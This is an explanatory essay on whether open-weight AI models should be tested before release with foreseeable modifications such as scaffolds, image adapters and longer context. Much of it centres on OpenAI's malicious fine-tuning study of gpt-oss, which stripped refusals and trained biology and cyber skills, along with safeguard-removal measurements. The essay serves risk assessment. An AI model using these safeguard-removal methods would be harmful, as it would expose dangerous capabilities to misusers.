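# Should open-weight AI models be tested with foreseeable modifications before release?

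## Open weights, added parts, and what a release test covers

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, they determine how the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. A model with 200 billion parameters consists of a file of 200 billion numbers and a fairly short program for calculating with them. Developers keep most of the best-known commercial models on their own servers, and customers send in text and get text back. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama family, the Chinese GLM and Qwen families, and gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only models that OpenAI published in August 2025.

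People have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and a university can adapt one to a language the developer neglected. These models also lag the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

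### Why a release is final

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are released. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reported on open weights under a presidential order, pointed out that a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can still share them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

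*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have done nothing about the copies people already had, and the model was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

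The developer also loses the protections of a hosted model. A company that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone running the weights on a private machine can leave the filters off. Altering a finished model also takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. So the developer's one good chance to find out what the model could do if misused is before release.

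### From a test score to a decision

Before releasing a model, developers can run a dangerous capability assessment, which tests whether the model could give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would score zero even if it could help an attacker, so testers first get past the refusals. They then use prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the model's best performance. This process is called elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

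OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a fair example of what release tests cover. One of its biology tests has 108 questions, in which the model must fix a serious error in a common laboratory protocol, given a description of what happened in the lab. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of lab experience also took the test, and their median score of 42% provides a baseline for a model's score. Other questions cover the five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release. The cyber tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string.

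Each test is a proxy for a step that an attacker would find hard, not an observation of an actual attack, so somebody has to judge what the scores add up to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "High" capability level in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff compare the scores with indicative thresholds for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the biology and cyber evidence on gpt-oss-120b and concluded that the model fell short of High, and OpenAI released it. With a hosted model, a result above the threshold would have called for more safeguards. A determined user can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so the score instead informs the decision whether to release the model at all.

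Developers may also weigh marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by running its biology tests on rival open models. The comparison is useful but can mislead. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another.

### An example model, and three things to add to it

An invented model will serve as the running example. It handles text only and has 200 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for running the token through the network and four for working out the corrections. For the example model that comes to

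6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the 10^25 mark that matters in European Union law.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may want it to do more than it could at release. A retrofit is a capability that someone other than the developer adds to a released model. The retrofits at issue here are tools, image input and a longer context.

Tools are the easiest part to add because they need no training. The model only produces text, so the outsider writes software, called a scaffold or often a "harness", that treats some of that text as commands. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed the basic loop in *ReAct* with a frozen model, meaning one whose weights they didn't change. They wrote six worked examples by hand for one set of questions and three for another, alternating lines of reasoning with commands to search Wikipedia or look up a phrase. The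 model continued in the same pattern. Each time it produced a search command, the software ran the search, pasted the result into the model's input and ran the model again, until the model produced a "finish" command with an answer.

Current scaffolds keep this loop and add much more around it. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) list eight components, including memory, permissions and retry handling. They note that redesigning the scaffold can change a fixed model's benchmark score several-fold without any retraining. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that uses gpt-oss-120b as its base model, also separates the scaffold from the weights, defining the scaffold as all the fixed code in the agent.

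Training still helps models use tools. The smaller models tested by Yao and colleagues handled the loop badly when given only examples, and did well only after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a modest dataset) with 3,000 sample runs. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web and run Python code before release, and supplied basic scaffolds for both. Some models may therefore be released with abilities that outsiders would have to add to others.

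Adding image input to a language model requires training a small new part, but not the model itself. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added image input to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They took an image encoder of about 400 million parameters from a different open model, Kimi K2.6. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. GLM-5.2 cannot use these lists directly, so the team trained a connector to convert them into the kind of lists it uses internally for tokens. The connector has 50 million parameters, about 0.007% of the size of the language model. The converted patches enter the language model in front of the question, as if they were words. The team trained the connector on about 131,000 conversations about single images, then on some 16,000 mathematics problems rendered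 as pictures so that the system could not get the answer without using the image. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen throughout. The resulting system could barely compare several images with each other, a task absent from its training.

Extending a model's context window means changing how it represents word order. Many current models use rotary position encoding. The model computes vectors for each token and matches them against those of other tokens. The encoding splits these vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly enough to distinguish neighbouring words, while others rotate so slowly that they distinguish only one region of a document from another. Past the trained length, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the matching scores can become very large.

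Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, got around this problem by scaling positions down to fit within the trained limit. If L is the trained window and L′ the longer one, the token at position m is given position m × L/L′. In the example model with a million-token window, the token at position 500,000 would be given position 64,000. The model then needs a little more training to adapt to the tighter spacing. Chen and colleagues extended Llama models from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768 with about 1,000 training steps, without adding weights or changing the architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts, without the scaling, had extended the usable window from 2,048 to 2,560 after more than 10,000 steps.

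Plain interpolation slows every pair equally, which blurs the fast pairs the model needs for telling neighbouring words apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that plain interpolation stopped working at around an eightfold extension, roughly what the example model would need to reach a million tokens. The paper's method slows only the pairs that need it. On Llama models, a pair that completes more than 32 full turns within the trained window keeps its speed, a pair that completes less than one turn slows by the full factor, and those in between get a blend of the two. Fine-tuning then takes less than about 0.1% of the original training data. Developers use this method themselves. OpenAI extended gpt-oss to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going from 8,192 to 131,072 in a separate stage after the main training run.

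The closest match to the example model's situation comes from Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*. They started with a published Llama model that already had a 128,000-token window and produced versions with one, two and four million tokens. Each took one billion tokens of further training, between 5 and 13 hours on 256 H100 processors, plus half an hour of tuning on instructions. One billion tokens is a fifteen-thousandth of what the example model's developer used. (The Llama model had only 8 billion parameters, so the same job on the example model would need a good deal more hardware.)

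Even that much training is not always necessary. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) patched the program that runs two open models so that the models, themselves unmodified, could retrieve facts from a million tokens of text. The patch keeps the most recent 8,192 tokens in place, stores the rest in ordinary memory, and brings back old passages that share rare words with the question. It misses passages that the question describes only in other words, so it works more like a search index than a longer context window.

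### Changes of other kinds

A retrofit changes what inputs a model can receive and what its outputs can trigger. Two other common modifications are easy to confuse with it. Fine-tuning on a subject, such as virology or legal drafting, changes what the model is good at but not its inputs or outputs. Removing refusals makes a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to decline, which mostly exposes ability the model already had. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

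These categories overlap somewhat. Extending a model's context usually involves some fine-tuning, and one person can make all of these changes to the same model. The distinction still matters for testing, because a developer can remove a model's refusals and train it intensively on biology without ever showing it a photograph of a culture plate.

### The choice

The developer of the example model can test it as released, with text input and output, a 128,000-token context window, and any included tool support. Or it can test the model with a scaffold, an image encoder, and a million-token context window, since others will be able to add these once the weights are public.

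The two assessments could produce different results. OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b's text-only architecture "inherently limits" its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. That was true of the model as released. But fourteen months later, Lee and colleagues gave image input to a text-only model six times as large without changing its weights, so "inherently" was too strong for a limit that others can remove. It is still disputed whether parts like these would raise a dangerous capability score enough to change a release decision, and whether the developer or whoever adds the part should be responsible for finding out.

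## The case for testing modified versions before release

When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, the usual safety evidence for an open-weight release was how often the model refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objected that such tests have "one key flaw" because they cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can train further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues work at OpenAI, and their results contributed to its decision to release the model.

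Their objection concerned fine-tuning. Applied to retrofits, the argument has five premises:

1. The developer cannot take the weights back.
2. Some people will run the model in a stronger configuration than the shipped one.
3. Some of those configurations are cheap to build and easy to predict.
4. At least one of them can reach a danger threshold that the shipped configuration does not reach.
5. The developer is best placed to find this out in time.

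If all five claims hold, the developer should test those configurations before publishing the weights. The claims about finality, users and cost are fairly secure, but the ones about the threshold and the developer's role are more likely to fail.

### Finality, users and cost

Open weights have "no undo button", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026). But the argument needs more than copies staying in circulation. Late discovery must also be costly, meaning that nobody can repair the damage quickly once the danger is known. That varies by domain: a software company can often patch a flaw within days, while nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen at that speed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, allow for this by counting society's ability to absorb harm among the four factors that set a release threshold. (Their framework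 is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models.)

Only one capable team has to modify a model for ordinary users to get the modified version. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who don't alter the weights to well-resourced actors with computing power comparable to a developer's. A professional team can alter a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues give the example of a model with its safeguards removed, but a model with added image input would spread the same way.

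The InternVL project published such a model on 26 August 2025, according to its release list (InternVL, 2025), three weeks after OpenAI published its study of the worst-case risks. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a report on a family of open models that accept images, describes how the model was built from gpt-oss-20b and an image encoder of 0.3 billion parameters.

The longest of Xu and colleagues' context extensions used about 3,300 processor-hours, or roughly $10,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Their model was small, and a larger one would cost more to extend, but Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, far more than $10,000.

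How easy a model is to modify depends on the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify which attacker they are considering before they run any tests. Zhang's profile covers technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without a profile, two developers can both report a "worst case" while assuming very different attackers.

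### Whether a retrofit can push a model over a threshold

Call the shipped model's score on a danger test *s*, the threshold *T*, and the gain from a retrofit *g*. The retrofit changes the verdict only if

s < T ≤ s + g.

A small gain from modification matters only for a model that is already close to a danger threshold. OpenAI reports that tools raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 14.9% to 19.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. If tools also added four points on a danger test with a threshold of 42%, a model that scored 39% as shipped would cross the threshold, but one that scored 30% would not.

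The gain could be much larger when a model scores low because it lacks something a modification can add. For example, developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. But Casper and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and others in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

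A search tool can fetch texts that were filtered out of a model's training data, and a longer context window can hold more of them. A filtered model might therefore pass a fine-tuning test and still become more dangerous when someone connects it to a search engine. This is the best reason to test retrofits like these separately from fine-tuning.

The finding has limits. Someone who can give the model the right page already has the information, so the added danger comes from the model's help in finding sources and combining them. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field would search it poorly, as human novices do, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

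The evidence from gpt-oss is less favourable to the argument. Wallace and colleagues found that browsing improved the biology results but hardly helped with cyberattacks, and no version they built reached OpenAI's High level. An added input may also work badly, so knowing that somebody can add image input doesn't show a developer how well the model will interpret images. UCSC-VLAA's *Well Formed Ill Grounded* compares the InternVL version of gpt-oss-20b with a sister model built on Qwen, using a general benchmark of image questions, and concludes that the gpt-oss version falls short. That benchmark was not a danger test, and another team might get more out of the same language model.

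### A measured gap, for safeguards

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how far a test of the shipped version can mislead when someone removes the model's safeguards. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, each as released and again with its safeguards removed.

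The researchers measured accuracy and compliance. They tested accuracy with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which were harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. They used the probability the model gave each option, so a refusal could not lower the score. Compliance was the share of openly dangerous requests that the model went along with, out of 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks.

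Multiplying the two gives what the authors call effective dangerous capability. The largest Llama model had a biology accuracy of 0.85. It complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests as released and 80% without safeguards, so its score went from 0.03 to 0.68. The difference, 0.65, is its safety gap. The same calculation from the published biology figures, using one removal method for all ten models, gives:

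| Model | As released | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between models' scores with and without safeguards widens as models grow. That is broadly right, though the rise isn't smooth. The Llama gap dips at 70 billion parameters because that model refused less as released. Among the Qwen models, much of the widening comes from the larger ones refusing more as released, and the score without safeguards levels off at 32 billion parameters. The Llama results are more worrying for anyone who tests only the released versions,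 because four of the five score close to zero even though what the models can do without safeguards climbs steadily with size.

The paper acknowledges that the score is a rough proxy, because it assumes that a model handles dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones. If the model handles them worse, the score is too high. The paper also covers only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist removal.

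The study supports testing retrofits, but only by analogy. Removing safeguards exposed knowledge that the models already had, since accuracy hardly changed except in the smallest Qwen model. Dombrowski and colleagues added no tools, image input or context, so their results are no evidence that a retrofit would raise accuracy. The results do show that a shipped model's score can stay low while the version that others can run becomes more dangerous.

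### Whether the developer can find out in time

The developer has the weights before anyone else and decides when to release them. It may also have better training methods than any outsider, as OpenAI did when it used its own reinforcement learning system to attack gpt-oss. After release, many more people can study the model, and they will probably learn more than the developer could. But *Beyond the Binary* warns that without evaluation before release, people may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold until somebody has misused it.

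A developer can be the first to test modified versions of its model without testing them thoroughly. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss before the release. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came to reaching them.

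The review also left out groups that might modify the model and have more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights, which people with fewer resources could then use.

The developer also has reasons not to test thoroughly, because it wants to release the model and a bad result would delay or cancel the launch. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

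A more basic objection is that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila in Montreal, making this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". If so, a developer that adds a scaffold and an image encoder, tests the result and finds nothing alarming has not shown that the model is safe to release. But testing modified versions is still worthwhile if it catches some dangerous models that a test of the shipped configuration would miss.

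The developer does not have to run the tests itself. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Outsiders with early access can try modifications the developer did not think of, and they have less at stake in the launch. A weaker premise, that only the developer can make sure somebody tests the model before release, is therefore easier to defend.

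### What the proposals cover

Those who favour testing modified versions ask for different tests, most of which involve fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues offer their method, malicious fine-tuning, as guidance for other developers rather than as a rule. They train a model to stop refusing requests, then train it to be skilled in biology or cybersecurity by having it practise with a web browser or a terminal.

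OpenAI's model card calls more broadly for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". That wording could cover image input and longer context, although the card names only fine-tuning. When outside reviewers raised a virology test that includes images, OpenAI ran a text-only version.

Dombrowski and colleagues want developers to evaluate models with and without safeguards, and they published their software so that others could do the same. They say a model should stay safe under "foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure". That principle could extend to later modifications, but their toolkit doesn't cover them.

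Casper and colleagues set out 16 open research problems, covering training data, resistance to tampering, evaluation, staged release and tracking models after release. They call testing models under tampering "necessary" for assessing real-world risk, and list fine-tuning, steering (altering a model's internal activity as it runs), editing and pruning as forms of tampering. Testing every variant would cost too much, so they want researchers to establish which modifications a worst-case test must include and which are redundant. They also want shared benchmarks and ways to evaluate the thousands of altered models already in circulation.

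Casper and colleagues are more specific about tools than the others are. They propose giving search tools to two models, one that lacks knowledge of a dangerous field and one that is competent in it, and comparing them on complex, realistic tasks. They also call for safeguards that still work when tools are added and are hard to remove by further training, which they describe as an unaddressed problem. But they present these as questions for researchers and don't make answering them a condition of release.

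Tse and colleagues come closest to a release rule. They tell developers to consider a range of possible variants, such as uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions, and reserve full open release for cases where both the original model and its likely modifications pose a broadly acceptable risk. Like the *Singapore Consensus*, they treat hostile fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment, though they would accept simpler evaluation for models well below the frontier.

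They also call for fresh tests after a material change in a model's architecture or use of tools. This reads most naturally as a rule for the developer's own changes, because a developer cannot retest a model each time a stranger alters a copy. None of these authors explicitly asks a developer to attach an image encoder to a text-only model, or to extend its context window, and test the result before release.

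## What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer modifying its own open-weight model and testing the result before release. Wallace and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT): the developer trains its model as a capable attacker might, then measures how dangerous the result is. The team used a near-final copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, so its scores differ slightly from those in the model card, which come from the release version.

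The team modified the model for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was not close to the High level in that area and some extra fine-tuning seemed unlikely to bring it to that level.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs), can gather specialised data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

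That last assumption depends only partly on money. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 processor-hours, which at $3 an hour would cost about $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. This attacker mostly lacks the expertise and data, and would also have to cover the cost of the failed runs that usually come before a successful one.

The test was stricter than this description suggests because the team used OpenAI's in-house reinforcement learning system. Wallace and colleagues also point out that someone could make the model more dangerous without intending to, since fine-tuning it for ordinary science or security work could produce the same skills.

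### How the team modified the model

The team first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. With slight adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team tested this anti-refusal version separately, so readers can see how much of any later gain comes from compliance and how much from skill.

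For the biology version, the team trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public and in-house biology question sets, and browsing data from Deep Research, OpenAI's web research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into published protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

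OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a web browser and a Linux terminal with security tools installed. To keep the model from cheating by looking up solutions online, the team used o3 to list the sites that carried them, then blocked those sites.

The study therefore covered only one kind of retrofit, tools. It mostly measured an improvement to an ability the model already had, because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to browse before release.

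### Biology: compliance and browsing

The team ran four biology tests of its own. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scored no higher than o3 was probably below High too. That inference holds only if OpenAI had tested o3 thoroughly.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned model against experts | Against o3 |
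|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of a biological threat | about 20% | above | below |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and obscure knowledge | 80% | below | one point above |
| ProtocolQA (fixing errors in published protocols) | 54% | below | below |
| TroubleshootingBench (fixing errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | below | below |

The expert scores were calculated differently. The 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers, while 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 individual experts. A model can score below the first kind of baseline and still beat most individual experts. On the multiple-choice test, for example, every model that OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%.

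Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals and from browsing. The gain was largest on the long-form questions, where the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released configuration and took its score as a measure of what the model could do would have missed the gain.

The model was still worse than experts at fixing protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness, and OpenAI's judgement that it stayed below High seems to have depended heavily on this result. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If protocol debugging is a poor measure of what holds back a real attacker, OpenAI's judgement has weaker support than four tests would suggest.

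SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four further tests. They covered work with particular pathogens, common molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and 70 questions that only a small number of experts could answer. Averaged over the four, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above the rival open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tested the model as an agent and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI reported that the model was below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

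The comparison with rival open models was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals, which also had no browser on OpenAI's own tests. Someone with a seven-figure budget could improve those models too, so gpt-oss's true lead was probably smaller than the published one. This supports the team's conclusion that the release added little marginal risk, which they repeated in the paper's version for the ICLR machine learning conference. They also warned that a series of such releases could reach the High threshold even if no single release made a large difference.

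The team also tried to raise the score by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. The paper reports results for this method only on the multiple-choice test of hands-on and obscure knowledge, where it did not help.

The team also checked whether holding back biology data had weakened the model. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model that is about as good on general benchmarks. After the team removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues infer that the cut had little effect, and that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology.

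The second inference is weak because halving a dataset leaves half of it in place. OpenAI also used a separate filter to remove material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This comparison does not show what would happen if someone put that material back, which the team lists among the things it did not test.

### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

The main cybersecurity test was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges the team had kept out of training. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Its score in the model card was three points below o3's.

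The model also had to chain several steps together to attack five simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's paper reports some success with hints, but its model card states that no model solved any scenario even with them. The paper's tests used a near-final copy of the model, which may explain the difference.

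Removing refusals and training the model to browse had both helped in biology, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The team had trained the model to use a browser while solving challenges, but it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in 4% of cases.

Most failures had little to do with knowledge of cybersecurity. The model misjudged time limits, made errors when calling tools, neglected hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues did not expect more cybersecurity training to help much, since the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. That conclusion is reasonable for fine-tuning, but a better scaffold might reduce these faults, for example by keeping track of time and reminding the model of what it has already tried.

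The team also trained the model to imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3, and had it suggest several next steps and pick the best one. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also keep trying after a failure. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published source code for flaws, since nobody would notice the failures. Hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

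### What the study left out

The study used basic scaffolds that did little more than let the model use a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance improved with more elaborate scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of the model. They also say that specialised security software and combinations of several models might raise the scores.

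An outside reviewer asked OpenAI to sample several attempts and select the best one in all of its tests. OpenAI declined because it had partly tried this in the cybersecurity tests and expected little further gain. But in the same model card, OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because "additional scaffolding or improved capability elicitation could substantially increase observed performance". Both statements can be true if the gains come from better scaffolds than the one the reviewer proposed, but then the study didn't test the scaffolds that matter most.

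The training was also limited, since the team ran reinforcement learning on a finished model but did no further general training on large amounts of text. Its cybersecurity exercises included no real, previously unknown software flaws.

The paper describes no test with added image input, or with a context window longer than the 131,072 tokens the model shipped with. Its appendix shows how the team handled a test that normally needs images. SecureBio's virology test asks about problems in the laboratory, and the original version includes pictures. Since gpt-oss cannot take images, the team ran every model on 101 questions that could be answered without them. The model card gives the size of the final test as 322 questions, so about two-thirds of it dropped out. (OpenAI also lists a run on all 322 among its responses to reviewers, but does not explain how a text-only model would have handled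 the pictures.)

Using only text questions is a fair way to compare text-only models, but it excludes the questions on which an image encoder would be most likely to make a difference. The study therefore does not estimate what image input would add.

A lack of time alone does not explain the omission. InternVL's version of gpt-oss-20b, which accepts images, appeared 15 business days after the release, one day more than the 14-day limit OpenAI set for its reviewers' suggestions. InternVL already had an image encoder and experience with this kind of work, and it used the smaller model, but OpenAI has also built models that accept images.

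### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the team. The results they saw came from a trial run in which OpenAI fine-tuned o4-mini the same way. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving their comments. This is a good time to ask for criticism because the developer can still change the experiment.

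METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR reports that this process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper. METR assessed only whether the method could show that an attacker might push the model over a threshold. It took no position on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

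The review produced 17 recommendations, and METR's own table shows what became of them:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes eight, but METR also wrote that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted in its model card. In the published card, OpenAI instead reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR's figure of nine may come from that line.

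Whichever count is right, OpenAI was more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones. Some of the improvements mattered. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and the earlier version turned out to have overstated how well models did, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added the training data on faulty protocols and a new protocol test whose answers were not available online.

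OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for the High level. It kept its biology thresholds private and did not explain how it had recorded them in advance, so outsiders cannot check that the thresholds came before the results.

The review's scope also excluded METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains and republishes the model. This exclusion weakens the worst-case claim, because an attacker who fine-tuned the start-up's version would have the start-up's improvements as well as their own.

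OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), offered a $500,000 prize fund to people who found new safety problems in the models. This brought in more testers, but only after the weights were public.

### Later models, and later uses of the method

The gpt-oss scores date from the summer of 2025, and open models have since become much better at cyberattacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. Kimi K3 then overtook it. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack.

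Kimi K3 has also completed a simulated attack on a company network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies that ran the test concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. OpenAI used five other networks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but gpt-oss could not finish even the exercises OpenAI rated easy.

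Britain's AI Security Institute has run similar tests. In July 2026, it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. It also planned to test Kimi K3 once the model's weights were public.

The clearest recent result in biology is for a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions with the biological content filter turned off and found that they beat every expert human score on its question-and-answer tests. If open models still lag the best closed ones by less than a year, they should reach that level by the spring of 2027, and some may have done so already. Wallace and colleagues had already written that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

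The reassuring result for gpt-oss does not apply to newer models. Fine-tuning barely changed the cybersecurity assessment, partly because gpt-oss was so far from being able to carry out an attack. The best open models are no longer that far from being able to do so.

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment for its next open models, two versions of gpt-oss released in October 2025 and trained to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the company had used no additional biology or cybersecurity data, and so judged that the earlier worst-case testing still applied. That judgment seems sound, since an attacker who wanted a dangerous model would gain little by starting from a classifier instead of the original gpt-oss.

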